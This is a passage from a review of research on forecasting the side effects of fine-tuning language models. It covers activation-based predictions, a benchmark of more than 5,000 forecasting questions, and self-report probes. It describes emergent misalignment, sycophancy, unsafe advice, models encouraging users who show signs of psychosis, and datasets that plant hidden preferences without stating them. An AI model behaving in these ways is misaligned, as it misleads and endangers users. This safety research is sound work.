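Developers usually want to know what a dataset will teach a model, rather than the effect of changing a single value. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the preference data used to train Olmo, an open model whose developers publish every stage of its training. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, then measured how far the difference pointed along the direction for each value. These measurements required no training and predicted the changes in Olmo's values with a rank correlation of 0.741.

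A longer account by the same team, *Where do LLM values come from*, covers more models and calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse. If a dataset makes a model refuse less, a method that detects only the drop in refusals will seem to have predicted changes in dozens of values. When the team wrote new test questions that didn't invite refusals, the value changes were still related to refusal, though less strongly.

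Activations had a clear advantage in one case. Some of a model's safety-related values declined after it was trained on faulty code. A method that compared only the text of the examples didn't predict this, because the text looked like ordinary programming. The method based on activations was moderately successful. It ranked the changes but didn't predict their size, so it couldn't have predicted how overtly misaligned some of the other models would become.

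### Putting a summary of the data into the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, go a step further and run the untrained model with a summary of the data inside it. (This is a different team from the one that found the "toxic persona".) The untrained model reads each training example, and the researchers record the activations at its last word piece. They average these over all the examples, separately at each layer, and call the average **h**. While the model answers test questions, they add the summary to its activations:

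*a*′ = *a* + *α***h**

where *a* here stands for the activations and *α* for the strength. The rate at which the model now gives a certain answer is the forecast of the rate after training.

This resembles steering, except that the researchers don't subtract the activations for an opposite set of examples. The summary therefore includes any hidden preference along with everything else the examples share, such as their format.

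The test used datasets that teach a preference without mentioning it. One consisted of lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love pandas. Neither keyword searches nor a language model that read the data detected the preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favoured animal, person or place.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
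| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third is in the right direction but doesn't show how complete the change would be. In a larger Qwen model, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

The New York forecast predicted a change in the wrong direction. The model also almost stopped naming the city after training on ordinary data with no hidden preference, so something about fine-tuning itself seems to have outweighed the preference in the data. A summary of the examples can't show such an effect.

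The choice of strength is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Picking the strength that came closest to the trained model would not be a forecast, because it requires knowing the outcome. The paper also describes choosing the largest strength at which the model still writes coherently, which a developer could do in advance.

No strength would have made the Reagan forecast accurate. In trials with summaries of 4 to 256 examples, the rate rose to 15–19% at a strength of 1 and 18–21% at a strength of 2, then fell below 12% at a strength of 3 as the model began to write nonsense. The summary moved the rate in the right direction, but the model broke down long before the rate matched the effect of training on 8,747 examples.

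The method also predicted that training on some harmless-looking instructions would make the model less safe. For a set with no safety-related topics, it forecast that the rate of unsafe answers would rise from 40.75% to 52.10%, and training raised it to 44.85%. Subtracting the summary instead of adding it hardly changed the rate, which suggests that the summary's direction mattered. For a second set, which did mention safety, adding the summary raised the rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it also raised the rate, to 48.00%, so that forecast may reflect a general disturbance to the model more than anything in the data.

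This method involves more simulation than the others here. It skips the training but still runs an altered model and examines its answers. On one graphics processor, training took 1,708 to 7,371 seconds and the forecast took 449 to 708, or about a tenth to a quarter of the time. The method predicts a rate, which is more specific than an ordering, but the rates are too unreliable to use as estimates of size.

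*Where do LLM values come from* points out that researchers have to know which behaviour to test for. If they don't, the method also saves less work than it appears to. The researchers found the preference for pandas by asking about favourite animals. A developer with no reason to suspect it might have asked about politics or medicine and seen nothing unusual.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses the original model's activations on each test question to predict how well aligned the answer will be after narrow fine-tuning. This could help a developer decide where to look for misalignment. But the formulas are fitted to scores from models that have already been fine-tuned, so the method can't make predictions until some training runs are done.

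### Can steering stand in for training?

Injecting a summary works as a forecast only if adding something to a model's activations has much the same effect as training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some reason to think that it can. In the paper's experiments, a model steered toward a trait wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model was trained on them. The second model's activations always shifted as steering would have shifted them, even when the trait didn't show in its answers.

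Steering and fine-tuning the same layers can have different effects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used both methods to alter a model's tendency to give unsafe advice. When they fine-tuned only a few neighbouring layers, the behaviour generally spread less to new subjects the later those layers were. Steering, by contrast, had its strongest effect in the middle of the model and often did little near either end. A forecaster who used steering to decide which layers are safest to train could therefore choose badly.

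In Liu and colleagues' study, the side effects of raising a value depended more on the training method than on which of the four models the researchers used. The matrices of different models trained by the same method had rank correlations of about 0.9. When one model learned from example answers and the other from preferences, the correlation was only about 0.65, and it was no higher when both started from the same base model.

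## Can side effects be forecast from training data or from other models?

A developer needs access to a model's internals to forecast side effects from its activations. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service lacks that access, but it has the training data and may know how similar data affected other models.

### What researchers expected

One option is to ask an expert to predict how the training data will change the model. Emergent misalignment, the broad harm that can follow training on a narrow flaw such as insecure code, suggests that this is unreliable. Jan Betley, whose team discovered it, called it "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine (2025). Before publishing, the team asked researchers who hadn't seen the result to predict it, and they didn't expect it, co-author Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

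Once the result was public, many people said they had expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who argued that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one field would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by citing the survey. Predictions made before a result are better evidence than people's later memory of what they expected. However, Evans called the survey "a little survey", and the team that made the discovery ran it.

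The commenter's argument would also have failed as a forecasting rule. Betley and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests, which also undermines human interests, but the model didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way.

### Five thousand forecasting questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind of foresight, with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, which are types of bad behaviour such as sycophancy or deception. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure mode more common.

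Ten of the datasets each teach one bad behaviour in one field. In one, an assistant praises flawed business plans, and in another it makes financial predictions without admitting any doubt. The team kept only examples that a monitoring model didn't flag as unsafe, so the flaws are hard to spot. Six more datasets contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real training collections, most with bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

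To find the right answers, the team trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, 20 times each. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four possible replies calls this a brilliant instinct. The failure counts as having emerged only if the model chooses such replies significantly more often than before, and if the increase is larger than

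floor = *m* + *K* × *s*

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after training on the six harmless datasets. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and *K* is 2. The floor is then 1.3 points, so a rise of 1.2 points doesn't count and a rise of 1.4 does. The team set *K* separately for each model, so that harmless training would rarely pass.

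They then tested forecasters on the five most capable models, using nine datasets they had held back. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases.

Because most answers are "no", a forecaster who always said "no" would be right 78% of the time without being able to tell which cases lead to the failure. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to one in which it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two cases in which it emerged, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three in which it didn't. The forecaster orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

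| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to be trained | 0.45 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| The failure's past frequency, with no other information | 0.71 |
| Three leading models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A formula with four signals | 0.80 |

All 17 leading models that the team asked directly did worse than someone who only looked up how often each failure had emerged before. On a version of the test with equal numbers of both answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right 49% and 51% of the time. Reading more of the dataset didn't help the two models that the team tested on this, which did best with 100 examples and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

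The prompted models had information about how the floor worked but not its value, because finding the value takes six training runs on the model in question. The missing value may explain some of the error in their probabilities.

### Models that forecast themselves

In this test, models did slightly worse than guessing when forecasting how they would respond to training. They might be expected to do better than outsiders, since the result depends on their own weights. However, Chen and colleagues point out that these models were weaker than the outside forecasters, so the low score may reflect poor forecasting ability in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

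Models may get better at forecasting side effects with practice. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes showing a model a set of training examples and training it to answer as it would after being trained on them. The experiment covers 100 areas of advice, such as careers and education. A judge scores how evil the predicted answers are, from 0 to 100, and compares this with the score for answers from a model that was actually trained on the examples. The method worked for a model with 4 billion parameters but not for one with 0.5 billion.

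### The four signals

The most accurate forecaster in the benchmark is a formula that combines four numbers, all available before the model is trained. Two of these numbers come from language models. One model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second model reads the report and scores, from 0 to 100, how coherently the data push towards each failure mode.

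| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Match | How coherently the data push towards this failure | −0.50 |
| Breadth | The dataset's highest match score for any failure | +2.40 |
| Starting point | How often the model already chose the bad answer | −0.19 |

Each signal enters the formula as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The weighted signals are added to −1.97, and the total *t* gives the forecast:

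probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. Raising the base rate by one standard deviation increases it to 27%. Raising match and breadth together by one standard deviation increases it to 48%.

Breadth has the largest weight because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. A dataset's highest match score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged after training. This fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, and it means an example of deception may be relevant to forecasting sycophancy, even though the two behaviours look different.

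However, the weights exaggerate the importance of breadth. Match and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so many different pairs of weights for them would give nearly the same forecasts. The negative weight on match results from this overlap and doesn't mean that teaching a behaviour makes it less likely. Chen and colleagues refitted the formula without each signal in turn to see how much the forecasts depended on it.

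| Signals removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.797 |
| Breadth | 0.809 |
| Match | 0.802 |
| Starting point | 0.782 |
| Match and breadth | 0.736 |
| Base rate | 0.655 |

Removing either breadth or match from the formula does not make its forecasts worse, but removing both leaves it with no information about the data. Removing the base rate worsens the forecasts most.

The most useful signal depends on the decision. If a developer is choosing between two datasets and is worried only about sycophancy, the base rate doesn't help, because it is the same for both. In comparisons within a single failure mode, the base rate alone scores 0.5, and reading the data raises the formula's score from 0.70 to 0.80. If the developer has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failures to watch for, the base rate helps but reading the data doesn't. In comparisons within a single dataset, the formula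 scores 0.84 with or without the reading.

Neither developer would learn much about their own model. Three of the four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth has little effect. But in the training runs, up to 40% of the variation in whether a failure emerged came from the particular combination of model and dataset, although this figure includes noise. The formula estimates how dangerous a dataset is in general, and misses most of the reasons why it causes failures in some models but not others.

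The formula's probabilities are fairly trustworthy. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), is 0.134, where lower is better. Forecasting 25% every time, roughly the frequency in the earlier runs, would score 0.17. The team also gave the same four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them by its own judgement. It ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant 25% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

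### Learning from weaker models

Developers often have smaller or older models that they can train cheaply on the same data. Chen and colleagues gave three leading models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the dataset in question, and the leading models' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement.

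Testing the change on a smaller copy of the agent partially simulates its effects, but it can miss side effects that appear mainly in capable models, as emergent misalignment did in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

The formula did better even though it had no results for the new dataset, but it still relies on simulation, because its base rates and weights come from 154 earlier training runs on other datasets. Once those runs are done, each new forecast needs only a reading of the data and a quick test of the untrained model. Using more than about 1,000 past cases hardly improved the forecasts.

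The results also held up when the team reserved different models and datasets for testing. Across 200 random splits, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so a developer with one new dataset could do noticeably better or worse than the main reported figure.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Every outcome in the benchmark comes from multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues describe as a proxy for open-ended behaviour. A model that picks the sycophantic answer from a list of four may not flatter a real user in a long conversation. Each dataset has only 1,000 examples. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the results may not apply to training on preferences or rewards. Because each question specifies the failure, the benchmark also doesn't test whether a forecaster would have thought to ask about it.

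The team also used the forecasts to clean a dataset. They took 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had passed a content filter, removed the 244 that seemed most likely to cause trouble, and trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, all four picked up less misalignment than when trained on all 1,000, but the largest reduction was only about 1.1 percentage points, and the others were below 0.3.

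For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better than deleting the ones the forecaster picked. An automated audit, in which another model questioned GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, also found no clear benefit from the filtering. The data may have contained little to remove. When the team mixed in 10% sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the resulting misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

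The side effects of training on a dataset may depend partly on features unrelated to its meaning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. When the lengths were matched without changing the meaning, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. A forecaster who judged only the content of the examples would have missed the cause. Earlier findings that a little harmless training repairs a model may be worth checking for the same problem.

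### Preference data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, proposes inspecting preference data before training a model on them. The method looks for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The developer decides which of these concepts the model may learn, and the method then adjusts the data or the rewards to match. The researchers found undesirable signals in existing preference data and reduced the unintended learning.

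A forecast based on a correct description of the preferences in the training data can still be wrong. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a version of Olmo that became less safe after training on a collection in which the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but much worse than what Olmo would have written by itself.

Suppose the model's own answers rate 8 out of 10 for safety, the preferred answers 5 and the rejected ones 2. The preferred answers are 3 points safer than the rejected ones, but moving towards them would make the model less safe. A forecaster needs to know how the model's own answers rate, as well as whether the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones.

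How easily a model's values change also depends on the values it starts with. When the team reversed the labels in one set of preferences so that they favoured refusing, Olmo's values changed more, and more predictably, than with the original labels. Both versions used the same pairs of answers, so the size of the difference between the answers couldn't explain this. Olmo had already learned to be fairly safe, and it was easier to push further in that direction than back.

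Training examples with opposite effects partly cancel out. Training Olmo on only the safer half of a set of conversations made it safer than training it on all of them. A dataset's average effect may therefore predict side effects better than its most striking examples do. After one round of training, Olmo began to encourage users who showed signs of psychosis. Researchers could use contribution scores to find the example most responsible, but they could also find examples that had the opposite effect, and the scores didn't show why these had failed to prevent the behavior.

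### From one subject to others

After training a model, a developer can measure the new trait on one subject to help forecast it on others. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often each trait appeared on the subject used in training and on others, such as cooking or home repairs.

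The two rates follow a simple law once each is converted to a probit. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The law is

probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ intercept + slope × probit(rate on the trained subject)

The table shows what it implies for an illustrative intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.6.

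| Rate on the trained subject | Its probit | Probit elsewhere | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

Each pair of subjects has its own line, and different models and training settings mostly fall on it. Mukherjee and colleagues measure the fit with *R*², which equals 1 when the line predicts every point exactly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. In the main results, *R*² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects. For the pair from medical advice to home repairs, it was 0.97.

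Predicting results for a new model is harder than fitting a line through models already measured. A line fitted to four models and tested on the fifth had a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. *R*² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, meaning the line was less accurate than the new model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for each trait.

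Olmo was the main exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A forecast based on those four would have overestimated how quickly Olmo's unsafe medical advice increased as its sports advice got worse, and the forecaster could not have learned from them that Olmo was different.

### Changing the slope

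Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training and two common ways of limiting how much a model changes. Gentler training made the trait spread less, but mostly because the model had learned less of it.

Training only later layers, which makes unsafe advice spread less, also lowers the slope. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the team trained the first three layers and 0.37 when it trained the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers across all ten pairs of subjects.

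A lower slope makes little difference until the model has learned the trait well. Suppose two lines both have an intercept of −0.5. When the rate on the trained subject is 50%, both give 31% elsewhere. At 98%, the steeper line gives 78% and the shallower one 59%. At 16%, the shallower line is worse, giving 19% against 13%. The measurements show a similar pattern. When the team compared runs with nearly the same rate on the trained subject, training the last layers lowered the rate elsewhere by a median of 2 percentage points. Among runs where the trained rate was at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

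Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the team trained. Its spread to new subjects is therefore easy to forecast but hard to prevent.

The measured rates depend on the judging criteria. For the same answers about medicine and home repairs, the judge model classed 25.4% as unsafe under the team's main instructions, but only 4.3% as misaligned under stricter criteria from Betley and colleagues. Both sets of criteria produced roughly straight lines. A forecaster should therefore use the same criteria throughout, since a line fitted to rates from one set can't be applied to rates from the other.

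The law can't give a forecast before training, because it starts from the trained model's rate on one subject. It also needs results from other models on both subjects to fit the line. With these, a developer can estimate the model's behaviour on home repairs without testing it there, but only for a trait that somebody has already decided to measure.

### Asking the model what changed

A developer who doesn't know what to test for could ask the trained model how it has changed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, then on data known to reverse it, and asked the model about itself along the way. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful, even though the conversation contained no examples of their behaviour.

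Ordinary side effects are unplanned and often much smaller. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models from a public website. Most people who upload such models trained them for a practical task that may not have involved safety. The team compared each model with its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, then asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

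When simply asked, the models gave the right answer 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. The team then trained small add-on modules to help a model report its own changes. The better of two designs compares the original model's activity with the part that fine-tuning added.

| Test of the better add-on | Qwen models | Gemma models |
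|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 73% | 61% |
| The most common answer, every time | 65% | 54% |
| New models, new categories | 56% | 52% |
| The most common answer, every time | 48% | 51% |

For new Gemma models and new categories, the add-on was hardly more accurate than giving the same answer every time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states did about as well as the add-ons in some of the tests, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has special insight into itself. Unlike the classifier, the add-ons can describe a change in words, and their descriptions were more accurate and complete than those of models without add-ons.

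In one study, models rated themselves as harmful after a large change. In the other, they had to state which way a small change went for one category out of 13, which is harder. A model's description of itself is probably more useful for warning of severe misalignment than for listing side effects, and the developer can get it only after training.
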